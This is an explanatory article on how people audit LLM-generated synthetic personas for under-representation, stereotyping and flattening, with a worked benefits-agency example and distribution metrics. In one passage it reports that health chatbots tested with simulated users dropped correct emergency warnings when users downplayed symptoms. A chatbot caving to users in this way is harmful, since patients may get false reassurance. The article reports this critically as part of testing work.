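# Human audits of synthetic agents before use: what they detect and what they miss

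## What synthetic agents are and what an audit is asked to catch

A synthetic agent is a person simulated by a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, which learns from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. To make an agent, a developer gives the model a description of somebody and tells it to answer or act as that person. The description is the agent's profile, which many papers call a persona. Companies and researchers now produce these agents by the thousand and use them to represent a target population, such as a country's voters or a clinic's patients. Before anything important depends on the results, somebody should check whether the agents resemble the people they replace. In a human audit, people check this by counting the agents, reading their profiles and comparing their answers with those of real people.

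### From attributes to answers

Most agents start as a short row of attributes. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) followed the usual steps to build agents for every US state. For each state, they drew 1,000 combinations of attributes such as age, sex and race from US Census Bureau data, without using a language model. They then had a model add details to these rows, with more freedom in some versions than in others. In the strictest version, the model filled in a form (income, education, occupation) from fixed lists. Another version added entries with no fixed list, such as political affiliation and leisure preferences. In the loosest version, the model wrote an open-ended description based on the census row.

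One of their sample profiles describes a 27-year-old Asian man in Manhattan who earns $185,000 as a data analyst, votes Democrat, practises Mandarin and taps his feet when he concentrates. The census row could have supplied his age, sex, race and state, but his salary, politics and foot-tapping are the sort of details a model makes up.

Li and colleagues put an agent's profile, a multiple-choice question and an instruction to stay faithful to the profile into one prompt. The model picks an option, and the tally over all agents is the simulated survey result.

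A generator consists of the model, prompts and code that produce the profiles, and generators differ a good deal in where they start. The one in *HAG* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), short for Hierarchical Agent Generation, starts with the topic of the simulation. A model picks up to five attributes that it rates as most important for the topic, and estimates how common each value is, given the values already fixed for earlier attributes. For academic discussions on the social network Bluesky, it picked education first, then occupation, country, language and age. Multiplying the estimates along a branch gives the share of agents with that combination of values. For example, if the model estimates that 60 percent of participants have a doctorate and that half of those are teachers, 30 percent of the agents will be teachers with doctorates. The program then looks for matching respondents in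 the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and has the model write extra agents where the survey has too few. On four topics that Chen and colleagues examined, the survey supplied 65 to 69 percent of the matches and the model wrote the rest.

Some companies base their agents on real people instead. The Palo Alto startup Simile built its first model from two-hour interviews with 1,000 people, according to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026).

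### Where people use them

Simile's customers use its agents for market research. The Star reports that the pharmacy company CVS Health consulted 400,000 "agentic twins" to learn how to get patients to take their medicine. Agents also suit product tests, because a company can try dozens of concepts in an afternoon. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), synthetic consumers write a free-text reaction to a product, and software converts the text into a score from 1 to 5 by measuring how similar it is to a set of standard statements.

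Opinion surveys are the most obvious use of synthetic agents, but a contested one. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reports for the Pew Research Center that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Policy researchers have used synthetic agents anyway, mostly for exploration. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) simulates how adults with different skills judge Canada's national AI strategy, and lists earlier simulations of vaccine hesitancy and of a basic income in a society of more than 10,000 agents. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) simulates up to 13,000 agents in a stadium for emergency planning, including students with accessibility needs.

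Agents can also test other software. In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) used simulated patients, parents and teachers to test three WhatsApp health chatbots in India, South Africa and Kenya, over more than 5,000 conversation turns. The chatbots recognised emergencies at first but backed down when the simulated user downplayed the symptoms. One agreed that reduced fetal movement at 32 weeks of pregnancy "can be normal". *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) uses simulated patients to look for risks in a decision aid about antidepressants.

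Critical applications are uses in which a wrong picture of a group could harm people. They include health chatbots, benefits, hiring and public policy, but probably not work on a soft drink.

### Three faults

A group or combination of traits is under-represented when it is rarer among the agents than in the target population, or absent. Suppose 3 percent of a region's adults care full-time for a relative and rent their home. A set of 1,000 agents should contain about 30 with both traits. If it contains four, the group is under-represented, even if the set has the right number of carers and renters overall.

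Stereotyping means that group membership determines agents' traits, statements and behavior more than it determines those of real people. An invented profile might read: "Marek, 44, came from Poland and works in a warehouse. He is a hard worker of few words, sends money home and does not trust officials." Some real man fits this description, so the profile alone is little evidence of stereotyping. The problem becomes visible when most of the Polish agents resemble Marek.

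Occasionally one answer is enough to reveal a problem with an agent. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, asked models to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, and one apologised that it could not "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border". They call this misportrayal, meaning that the agent resembles what outsiders imagine about a group more than what its members say about themselves. They argue that online text seldom reveals who wrote it, so a model learns about a named group largely from text that mentions the group, and outsiders write much of that. The models they tested date from 2023, but the idea is still relevant.

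Flattening, which Wang and colleagues also named, means that agents within one group differ from each other less than real members of that group do. For example, a set of agents might include 40 single mothers, 38 of whom work part-time in a shop or a care home and feel tired but proud. No single profile is wrong, but the set is missing the surgeon, the student, the woman who has just lost her job and the one who would rather not talk about it.

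A population can have one of these faults without the others. The table uses invented figures for a question asking people to rate, from 0 to 10, how confident they feel about filling in a long form online. The last column gives the share of variation in the answers explained by age group.

| Population | Share aged 50+ | Average, under 50 | Average, 50+ | Standard deviation within each group | Variation due to age group |
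|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 50% | 6.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 6% |
| Agents, under-representation only | 10% | 6.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 2% |
| Agents, stereotyping only | 50% | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| Agents, flattening only | 50% | 6.1 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 4% |
| Agents, stereotyping and flattening | 50% | 6.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

Flattening can produce stereotyping without changing any average, as the bottom row shows. Both averages there are exactly right, so an auditor who compared only averages would find no problem. But individuals within each age group hardly differ, so age accounts for half of the variation, about eight times as much as among real people.

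Real models can show something close to the flattening-only row. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 profiles with 26 attributes each and had the agents rate 131 ethical scenarios on a five-point scale. The political ideology in the profile explained at most 0.5 percent of the variation in any model, so the agents were not splitting into political camps, and often they simply agreed. With one small model, Qwen3-4B, the agents effectively used 1.2 of the five options on average, and on 17 scenarios every agent gave the same rating. Xiao and colleagues had no human ratings of these scenarios, so we don't know how much less varied the agents were than people, though it seems unlikely that 1,144 varied people would agree completely on 17 scenarios. The models were mostly small open ones, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

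The faults can also occur together. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that synthetic respondents in the Pew study tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers nearly universal.

### One sentence of advice

In the ethics statement of their paper on HAG, Chen and colleagues warn that biases from the language models and the survey data can persist in the agents. For critical applications, they recommend a "human-in-the-loop" approach, in which people audit the generated agents for stereotyping and under-representation of marginalised groups before deployment. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), on using personas to probe AI systems for unsafe behaviour, also advises treating the pool of personas as "an artifact to audit". *HACHIMI* (2026), which presents a generator of student personas, warns that minority experiences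 may be under-represented and recommends validating conclusions against real students "when feasible".

The advice is sensible, but nobody could carry it out as it stands. Chen and colleagues do not say who should review the agents, though a sociologist, a benefits adviser and a Polish warehouse worker would notice different things about Marek. They don't say how many agents to read, and reading ten out of 10,000 is a very different audit from reading 1,000. They name no standard of comparison, without which "under-represented" has no meaning. Nor do they say whether one caricature is enough to reject the set or whether 5 percent would be tolerable. They also leave out flattening, so an auditor who followed their advice exactly could approve the 40 single mothers.

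The same paper does describe a human check, with reviewers and sample sizes, but it doesn't supply the missing instructions. Chen and colleagues recruited ten doctoral candidates in sociology, who read samples of up to 92 agents from populations of 2,000. They verified the demographic labels that a model had inferred for the reference population and the scores given by an LLM judge, a language model that rates profiles in place of a person. The judge scored whether an agent's attributes fit together logically and whether the most common types of agent were plausible for the topic. Marek would probably score well on both, because a stereotype is a very plausible type.

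Mittal and colleagues made more progress on one of the open questions. The local experts who ran each health chatbot checked the simulated conversations against a sample of earlier conversations with real users. They sent the simulated conversations back for changes over several rounds, until they judged them representative enough. This was a real human audit, with suitable reviewers and a real standard, but it ended when the experts were satisfied, a stopping point that another team could not easily reproduce.

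### Profiles, answers and conclusions

An auditor can examine the agents' profiles, the answers the agents give, or the conclusions people draw from those answers. A pass on one does not mean the next would pass.

Faults in profiles affect simulation results. When Li and colleagues simulated the 2024 US presidential election with one model, the agents with only census attributes came closest to the real result, while the agents with free-text profiles voted Democrat in every state. The free-text profiles were full of words like "love", "proud" and "community" and rarely mentioned hardship. A person who read fifty of them might well have become suspicious before the simulated election.

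Sound profiles can still lead to poor answers. Xiao and colleagues screened 2,000 combinations of attributes by hand and rejected 856 for gaps or contradictions, but the agents built on the rest still clustered. When the agents introduced themselves in free text, 89 percent mentioned their gender and only 23 percent their social class, averaged over the eight models. Reading the profiles would not reveal this omission, because the profiles do include social class.

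The conclusions drawn from agents' answers need a separate check. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses a comparison of models with 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant among people. A researcher who tested the agents only on known effects would trust them, and would then report effects that don't exist. Hullman and colleagues argue that a resemblance between agents and people in one setting can justify exploration, such as choosing which study to run next, but cannot guarantee that answers in a new setting are free of systematic bias. To confirm a hypothesis, they favour combining the agents' answers with a sample of human answers and correcting statistically for the difference.

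How much an audit must establish therefore depends on the claim. Mittal and colleagues showed that health chatbots can back down from a correct warning, and a few believable conversations are enough to show that. They could not use their simulated users to estimate how often this happens to real patients, because they deliberately filled the scenarios with difficult cases. To support a claim about frequency, the agents must be in the right proportions and behave like the people they represent.

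### An invented example: the benefits agency

In this invented example, a regional benefits agency has built a chatbot that asks people about their circumstances, tells them which benefits they can claim and helps them fill in the form. The region has 1.2 million working-age adults, and the agency buys 10,000 synthetic agents to stand for them, so each agent represents about 120 people. A generator draws attributes such as age, sex, ethnic group, first language, disability, household, work, income and housing, and a language model turns each agent's attributes into a profile of about 150 words. Each agent then talks to the chatbot. Since staff can work out from the attributes what each agent is entitled to, they can count how often the chatbot gets it wrong.

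The agency wants to find the chatbot's mistakes and to know what share of each group would receive a wrong answer. It will use those shares to decide whether to launch and where to keep staff on the telephones, which makes the application critical. If carers who rent are missing from the agents, nobody will see the chatbot fail them. If every agent with limited English writes patient, complete sentences, the chatbot will seem to work for people it would turn away.

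An audit of these agents would go through the following steps, with the cheap counting before the expensive reading:

1. Write down what the agency will use the simulation for and whom the agents should represent, choose the reference data (the census, survey or other human data for comparison), and settle what would count as failure before anyone looks at an agent.
2. Count the groups and combinations of traits among the 10,000 profiles and compare them with the reference data.
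3. Choose the reviewers, find out how reliably they recognise a faulty profile, and work out how many profiles they must read.
4. Have them read that sample for stereotyping and flattening, possibly with an LLM judge to screen the profiles that no person will reach.
5. Compare what the agents say and do with what real people in the region say and do.
6. Decide whether to use the agents, repair them, restrict them to certain questions or reject them, and record which conclusions the simulation may support.

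## Deciding whom the agents should represent

The audit's first step is to decide the use, the target population and the reference data, and these choices can determine its result. Suppose 4 percent of the benefits agency's agents speak limited English. That might match the share among the region's adults, while the real share is 9 percent among people who claim benefits and 2 percent among people who already use the agency's website. An auditor could pass or fail the same 10,000 profiles depending on which of these populations the agency wants them to represent.

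### Why "the general population" is too vague

The most common choice in research is "the general population", which leaves out the country, the date, the age range and the reason for asking. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 studies that gave personas to language models, all from leading AI venues between January 2023 and April 2025. In 27 of them (43 percent), the personas represented an undifferentiated general population. A quarter of the studies represented users of a particular platform, such as a Reddit forum about journaling, and three represented patients or another healthcare population. Only 22 studies (35 percent) discussed in their main text whether the personas were representative.

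Many of these studies tested whether a chatbot could adapt to a user or stay in character. They didn't need a precise population for that, and an invented person who loves Disney World is good enough. The review also covers only papers with "persona" in the title or abstract, so it probably misses a lot of market research and social science. But the attributes in these studies should worry anyone who wants to reuse their profiles in a critical application. Twenty-five studies mentioned gender, while disability, language and economic status, which a benefits agency could hardly do without, came up in five each.

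A very large set of profiles can still be unrepresentative. The bank in *PersonaFactory* (2026) holds 743,010 profiles from 177 countries, but the people in it are younger, better educated and more digitally fluent than a representative population, with a concentration of students and technology workers. An agency that drew its agents from this bank would mostly test its chatbot on people who could fill in the form without help.

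Batzner and colleagues turned their review into a checklist with six parts. For the benefits agency, the questions would be roughly these:

1. Application: what task will the agents perform, and in what setting?
2. Population: whom do they represent, and which attributes do the profiles include?
3. Data source: where did the profiles come from, and how did the developers build them?
4. Ecological validity, meaning how closely the experiment resembles real life: are the proportions realistic, does evidence about real people support the attributes, and would real claimants talk to a chatbot this way?
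5. Reproducibility: can outsiders obtain the code, the documentation and the complete set of profiles?
6. Generalisability: did the team compare results across groups and with other methods, and did it disclose its funding, its limitations and its own background?

The question of how real claimants talk is easy to overlook. In 38 of the 63 studies, the whole interaction was artificial. For instance, researchers would tell a model to suppose there is a politically liberal person who opposes military expansion, which few users would type. Real claimants don't open by listing their attributes either. They might write that their hours got cut and ask what happens now.

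The checklist is mostly about disclosure. A team could answer every question honestly and still have poor agents, since Batzner and colleagues set no limit on how far the agents may differ from the target population. But a team has to name the use and the population before anyone can set such a limit.

### Real proportions or the full range

Once the agency has named a population, it can represent that population in two ways. It can match real proportions, so that a group that makes up 3 percent of the region's adults gets 3 percent of the agents. Or it can aim for support coverage, which means spanning the range of people or opinions that exist, however rare. A set of 10,000 agents in real proportions might include one deaf man who reads only Polish. A set built for coverage would include him on purpose, along with many others nearly as unusual, and would have fewer ordinary cases.

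The proportions of different groups among the agents matter when someone will quote a percentage from the simulation. Suppose the chatbot gives a wrong answer to 30 percent of carers who rent and to 5 percent of everyone else. If carers who rent are 3 percent of adults, the true error rate is 5.75 percent. If the agency makes them 20 percent of its agents as a precaution, the simulation will show 10 percent.

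Coverage matters when the aim is to find faults, as in Mittal and colleagues' tests. VERA-MH, an evaluation of mental-health chatbots, oversamples users at high risk. Matching real proportions is wasteful for this purpose, because the agency would have to run 10,000 conversations to include the deaf Polish reader once.

Coverage is hard to achieve because language models tend to write variations on the same agreeable person, even when a developer asks for diversity. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by improving the code that generates profiles instead of the individual profiles.

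First, a model wrote 50 questionnaires. For each one, it started from a short description of a group, such as elderly people in a Japanese village in 2010, and chose two or three scales on which those people might differ (community cohesion, use of technology, attachment to tradition). It then wrote statements for each scale, with five possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

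The generator first drafts a brief description of every person, which determines where each one falls on the scales, and then expands each description into a full profile. A model plays the resulting agents and answers the questionnaire. An agent's average answer on each scale gives its coordinates in a space of two or three dimensions, so 25 agents become 25 points.

Paglieri and colleagues scored each cloud with six measures:

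- coverage: the share of the space that lies within a set distance of at least one agent
- hull volume: the size of the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the agents, like a rubber band stretched around pins
- average distance between pairs of agents
- smallest distance between any two agents, which exposes near-duplicates
- largest gap: the radius of the biggest empty region
- evenness: how far the agents depart from an even spread over the space

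A single measure would be easy to game. For example, a few agents with extreme views can produce a large convex hull even if no agents hold views in the middle.

The scores then guided AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to edit a program repeatedly and keeps the best-scoring versions. Over 500 rounds, the model rewrote the generator's prompts and sampling logic. Some of its instructions were specific, such as to add people with internal contradictions, and one was just to propose a crazy idea. The best generator beat the alternatives on average on ten questionnaires held back from this process.

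None of the six measures compares the agents with real people, so a generator could score well by inventing kinds of people who don't exist. To check this, Paglieri and colleagues compared 100 agents from each method with 1,000 human responses from online Big Five personality tests, which measure openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In the last column, a lower number means the agents' proportions are closer to the human ones.

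| Source of the agents | Agents within the human range | Share of the human range covered | Distance from human proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved generator | 98.0% | 62.9% | 0.99 |
| Generator that Claude Opus 4.6 revised for diversity | 100.0% | 54.1% | 2.16 |
| Nemotron profiles, based on US demographic statistics | 100.0% | 51.5% | 3.00 |
| Concordia generator, which invents formative memories | 100.0% | 44.0% | 3.73 |
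| A name and nothing else | 100.0% | 28.1% | 5.03 |

Surprisingly, the generator built for coverage also came closest to human proportions, probably because the other agents bunch together so tightly that spreading them out improves both coverage and proportions. Demographic realism evidently doesn't guarantee a realistic range of personalities. This also showed in a simulated car crash, where agents from the other methods stayed polite and cooperative even though a distracted driver had badly damaged their car. Some of the evolved agents lost their temper, as some claimants will with a chatbot.

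The evolved generator had an advantage over Nemotron because its input includes the scales it should cover. One of its sample profiles, for a laid-off electrician called Elias, even includes a score on one of those scales, in the sentence "My AGI Threat Appraisal is sky-high at 0.91" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). When a profile contains the score, the agent's questionnaire answers partly repeat it. But this can't fully explain the wider coverage, since the generator that Claude revised also worked from the scales and covered much less. A larger problem for an audit is that people who take personality tests online are not a representative sample of any country's population. Agents could also cover every personality and still leave out whole groups, such as carers who rent.

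Paglieri and colleagues argue, correctly in principle, that developers can always re-sample a population with full coverage to match whatever proportions they need. If the agency counts each of its surplus carers as 0.15 of a person and everyone else as 1.21, the misleading 10 percent returns to 5.75 percent. But the agency has to know that the real share is 3 percent to set these weights, and weighting can't add people the generator never wrote. Even the best generator in the table left 37 percent of the human range empty.

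### When the reference data are wrong

The agency will look up that 3 percent in a census, a survey or its own records, any of which may be wrong. For example, Britain's main survey of household incomes, the Family Resources Survey, undercounted families on universal credit, a benefit for people of working age. The Institute for Fiscal Studies reported in 2026 that 9 percent of families received it in 2022–23 according to the survey, but 12 percent according to government records. Some recipients had not mentioned it to the interviewer. Others were missing from the sample, and weighting the survey by age, sex, region and housing tenure had not made up for them. A set of agents that matched this survey would contain too few benefit claimants, and auditors who compared the agents with the survey would not detect the error.

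The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which is responsible for the survey, has since corrected part of the error by linking respondents to their benefit records. The Government Analysis Function's *Integrating administrative data to improve the Family Resources Survey* reports that statisticians can now find the National Insurance numbers of more than 95 percent of respondents. Linking corrects respondents' answers but doesn't add people missing from the survey. DWP intends to give claimants more weight, but its *Family Resources Survey Transformation* reports that technical problems and gaps in the data prevent this for now. The IFS notes that the existing weights are based on projections from the 2011 Census.

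Benefit records are more up to date but also incomplete. DWP reports in its annual compendium of benefit statistics that in September 2025 it stopped collecting the ethnicity of new claimants of two benefits, one for jobseekers and one for people too ill to work. It will not publish ethnic breakdowns for these benefits again until at least 70 percent of the records include ethnicity. Benefit records also leave out people who are entitled to a benefit but have never claimed one, who are largely the people a chatbot that explains what they can claim is meant to help.

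Data are scarcest for combinations of traits. When Chen and colleagues looked for real people to match their simulated populations, the World Values Survey supplied 79 percent of the matches with up to three attributes per agent, but only 25 percent with up to nine. The agency would have the same problem. A region with 1.2 million of the UK's roughly 43 million working-age adults would have about 450 of the 16,000 households in the Family Resources Survey. If 3 percent of those included a carer who rents, the estimate would rest on 13 or 14 households, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.5 percent. Pooling several years of the survey would narrow the range, but some of the data would be older.

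### When a model supplies the reference data

Sometimes no survey covers the target population. Nobody has a census of the people who discuss climate change on Bluesky, for example, so Chen and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to estimate the makeup of such groups. The model read what people had written on 15 topics across Bluesky, Amazon and the film site IMDb, and inferred attributes such as age, gender, education, income, occupation and social class. Chen and colleagues treated these estimates as the ground truth, the correct answer for scoring a generator. By this standard, HAG reduced errors in the Bluesky populations by 37.7 percent on average, compared with asking a model to write the agents directly.

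HAG's target shares are also a model's estimates, so the comparison is between one model's estimates of a population and another's. If both models overestimate how rich people who discuss science online are, the agents will score well even though they don't represent those people accurately.

The ten sociologists who checked samples of this work agreed with GPT-4o 92 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues also removed explicit statements, such as a user's mention of their income or religion, and found that the model answered "Unknown" in 94.3 percent of these cases. Three runs on the same texts gave consistent results 95.8 percent of the time. These checks suggest that the labels are stable and that an informed reader would usually find them reasonable.

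The sociologists couldn't establish who the users were, because the datasets contain no detailed demographic labels. They could judge only whether a label suited the text. The model was prompted to infer education partly from vocabulary and age partly from language style. It may well label a bus driver who writes elegant posts about Roman history a graduate, and a sociologist reading the same posts might make the same mistake. The reference data would then contain the stereotype, and agents that conformed to it would score better in an audit.

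An overall agreement rate can also hide complete failure on a small group. A model can mislabel every member of a group that makes up 8 percent of users and still be right 92 percent of the time. The sociologists' figure gives even less detail, because it combines the demographic labels with the LLM judge's scores and isn't broken down by group.

*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's guesses about 1,000 Twitter users, based on 10,000 of their posts, with how those users described themselves in a survey. Claude Sonnet 4.5 inferred users' race from single posts with 79 percent accuracy, but 79 percent of the users were White. It identified 96 percent of White users correctly, but only 22 percent of Hispanic users and 17 percent of Black users. For age, education and income, it did no better than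 always naming the most common category.

GPT-4o had each user's collected posts, so Chen and colleagues' labels are probably better than this. But more text may not be enough. In an earlier study, *Polarization by Default* (2026), the same four researchers gave two small open models up to 20 posts per author at first, and more if the models disagreed. They did not infer demographics for Bluesky or Reddit users because their data from those sites had no profile bios, and without bios the models detected only about 30 percent of minority authors.

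The HAG paper is inconsistent about how the model should handle unclear cases. Its text describes an instruction to answer "Unknown" when there are too few clues, but the printed prompt has the model choose the most common or general option. The first rule removes people who reveal little about themselves from the reference data, while the second counts them in the majority and shrinks small groups further.

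A better check would be to ask some of the users to describe themselves, making an extra effort to reach small groups, and then report the model's accuracy separately for each group. About 100 people per group would be enough to estimate that accuracy to within 10 percentage points.

### The agency's specification

A one-page written specification is enough to keep people from redefining the population later to suit the agents. The agency and the figures here are invented.

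| Item | What the agency writes |
|---|---|
| Use | Find the chatbot's mistakes and estimate what share of each group would get a wrong answer, to decide on the launch and on telephone staffing. Do not use the agents to forecast how many people will claim. |
| Target population | The 1.2 million working-age adults living in the region on 1 January 2027, whether or not they claim benefits, including people in hostels and temporary housing. |
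| Main set | 10,000 agents in real proportions. All published percentages come from these. |
| Extra set | 500 agents in rare or difficult situations, chosen for coverage. Staff use these only to find mistakes. |
| Groups to check | Carers who rent (about 300 agents expected), people with limited English, disabled people who live alone, and others that local advice centres and claimants suggest. |
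| Reference data | The census for age, sex, ethnic group and housing; benefit records for current claims; the income survey for earnings. Each entry includes the date, the number of people behind the figure and the known gaps. |
| Model-inferred data | None, unless staff have compared the labels with people's own descriptions, group by group. |
| Failure | Any listed group is absent from the main set or has less than half the expected number of agents. |
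| Responsible | One named manager, who signs and dates the page. |

Some groups will have no usable figure. For instance, nobody may have counted the disabled people in the region who live alone and speak limited English. The agency should record this, and either pay for a small survey or leave the expected number blank. Agents representing such a group can still reveal mistakes in the chatbot, but the agency can't use them to estimate how many people those mistakes would affect.

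## Counting which groups are present and which are missing

The audit's second step is quick because a program can count all 10,000 agents in seconds, and nobody has to draw a sample or read anything yet. But someone has to choose what to count, and counting one attribute at a time can miss a very large gap.

### The missing young disabled people

Suppose the agency's reference data, scaled to 10,000 people, includes 2,000 people under 30 and 1,500 disabled people, with 200 people in both groups. The generator matches both totals exactly but makes only 40 agents who are both under 30 and disabled.

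| Group | Reference | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 and disabled | 200 | 40 |
| Under 30, not disabled | 1,800 | 1,960 |
| 30 or over, disabled | 1,300 | 1,460 |
| 30 or over, not disabled | 6,700 | 6,540 |
| All under 30 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| All disabled | 1,500 | 1,500 |

An auditor who checked age and disability separately would find no error, although four fifths of the young disabled people are missing. This might happen if the generator uses a model that assigns disability based on each agent's age and associates disability with old age. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because a random draw would rarely differ from the expected 200 by more than 30.

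Under its specification, the agency rejects any set in which a listed group has less than half its expected number, and 40 is well below 100. But the list includes disabled people who live alone and not young disabled people, so the set will pass unless an advice centre or a claimant suggests adding them to the list.

### Measures of distance and diversity

Researchers often summarise a comparison like this in one number. If they average the scores of single attributes, as Chen and colleagues did for HAG, this set of agents gets a perfect result. It is better to use the same measures to compare combinations of attributes, but the results still need careful reading.

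In the formulas below, p is a group's share of the reference population, q is its share of the agents, and Σ means the sum over all groups.

- Total variation distance: ½ Σ |q − p|
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: Σ p log₂(p/q)
- Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence: ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m), where m is the average of p and q
- Gini–Simpson index: 1 − Σ q²

Total variation distance, KL divergence and JS divergence are all zero when the agents match the reference exactly. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, use total variation distance because it has a simple meaning. It is the largest difference between the agents and the reference in the share of any group formed from the counted categories. KL divergence, from information theory, is the average number of extra bits needed to describe real people with a code designed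 for the agents. JS divergence compares both populations with their average, which keeps it between 0 and 1. The Gini–Simpson index measures diversity within one population, as the chance that two people picked at random belong to different groups.

| Measure | Age alone | Disability alone | Age and disability together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0 | 0.032 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0 | 0.026 |
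| JS divergence | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Gini–Simpson, reference | 0.320 | 0.255 | 0.501 |
| Gini–Simpson, agents | 0.320 | 0.255 | 0.513 |

Even the last column would worry few people. A JS divergence of 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1 looks like an excellent match. It would rise only to 0.011 if the agents included no young disabled people, because that group is 2 percent of the population and these measures give small groups little weight. The Gini–Simpson index is higher for the agents than for real people because the generator also made too few agents in the largest group, people over 30 without a disability.

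KL divergence does reveal when a group is completely absent from the agents, because q is then zero and the result is infinite. Analysts often avoid the infinite result by adding a small number to every count, but then the result no longer reveals the absence. They may also calculate the divergence with p and q swapped, and then an absent group contributes nothing.

The plain ratio q/p is more useful than any of these summary measures for finding a missing group. For young disabled people it is 0.2, and averaging across groups doesn't hide it. The summary measures are good for comparing two generators or tracking one over time, but auditors shouldn't use them to decide whether a set passes.

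### Comparing associations with reality

Auditors can also measure how strongly two attributes are associated. The usual measure for categories is Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (the strongest possible).

To calculate it, the auditor first works out how many agents each combination would have if the attributes were unrelated. Since 20 percent of the agents are under 30 and 15 percent are disabled, 3 percent, or 300, would be both. The next step is to take the difference between the actual and expected count for each combination, square it, divide by the expected count and add up the results. This sum is called chi-squared (χ²). Then

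V = √(χ² / (n × k))

where n is the number of agents and k is one less than the number of categories in whichever attribute has fewer. For two yes-or-no attributes, k is 1.

In the reference data, each of the four combinations differs from its expected count by 100, which gives a χ² of 49 and a V of 0.07. Among the agents, each differs by 260, which gives a χ² of 331 and a V of 0.18. By the usual rules of thumb, 0.18 is still a small association for a table of this size.

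The target for V is 0.07 rather than zero because disability becomes more common with age. A V of zero would require 300 young disabled agents, 50% more than there should be.

A set of agents can match the target V and still have the wrong proportions, because V has no sign. A set with 400 young disabled agents, twice the right number, would also have a V of exactly 0.07. An auditor can use V to find suspicious pairs of attributes, but then has to look at the counts.

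### A million synthetic Koreans

A problem like the agency's occurs in Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a widely available dataset of a million profiles of Korean adults that the chip company NVIDIA released in April 2026. According to its documentation, sex, income, education and field of study each influence an agent's occupation, with no interactions between them. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, tested how this affects the combinations of traits in the profiles.

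Age and sex matched the official statistics closely, but the dataset's share of people with bachelor's degrees was 7.1 percentage points too high, and its share of unmarried people was 9.3 points too low. The links to occupation were much weaker than in reality. The association between field of study and occupation (V) was 0.08 in the dataset and 0.24 in a survey of Korean graduates. In that survey, the shares of engineering and humanities graduates in machine-operating jobs differed by almost 15 percentage points, compared with one point in the dataset.

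The association between sex and occupation (V) was 0.21 among the agents, against 0.36 in official data, and women's share of male-dominated occupations was two to three times too high. Sex is less closely linked to occupation for these agents than for real Koreans, which is the opposite of stereotyping. It is still a fault if the agents are used to study how a policy would affect women in Korea. The exact result is uncertain because Bae had to sort 2,120 free-text job titles into nine official classes, and some reasonable ways of sorting them bring the figure above his limit.

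That limit required a V of at least 70 percent of the real value. It suits a generator that is known to ignore associations, but the agency's agents would pass with a V 2.6 times the real value. An agency that doesn't know whether its generator understates or overstates associations needs an upper limit too.

Song and Hong examined the same dataset by sex, age group and province, which make 204 combinations. The total variation distance between the profiles and the population register was 0.018 for April 2026, compared with 0.006 for the 2024 census of Korean nationals. The distances differ because the population had aged and the register counts some people whom the census leaves out. For example, people aged 70 and over were 15.2 percent of the profiles and of the 2024 census, but 16.3 percent of the 2026 register. Song and Hong also calculated that a perfect generator drawing a million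 people at random would score about 0.005 from chance alone. The agency has a hundredth as many agents, so with the same 204 combinations chance would produce a distance about ten times as large, or 0.05, and an auditor who expected a score near zero would reject even a perfect generator.

### How many combinations to check

The number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added. *A Generative Framework for the Creation of Multi-Attribute Geographically-Explicit Synthetic Population* (2026) points out that five attributes with four categories each make over a thousand combinations, and that published totals don't show how the attributes occur together. If all 1,024 combinations were equally common, 10,000 agents would provide about ten for each. About 35 combinations would still fall below half their expected number by chance, and the agency could spend weeks investigating them.

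Staff can, however, check every pair of attributes. The nine attributes in the profiles make 36 pairs, and staff can compare the table of counts for each pair with the reference. They can then add the larger combinations that matter for benefits, such as disabled people who live alone and speak limited English. If a combination should have fewer than about 20 agents, a shortfall may well be due to chance, and staff can find out by producing more agents with the same generator.

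Auditors should check early which groups are present and which are missing, because later processing may not be able to add a missing group. In *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026), researchers had language models generate answers to a US health survey and then fitted populations to official totals. The fitted populations were close to those totals, with average divergences of about 0.02. But GPT's survey data included nobody without health insurance, and the fitting could not add uninsured people.

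### Forty-one occupations

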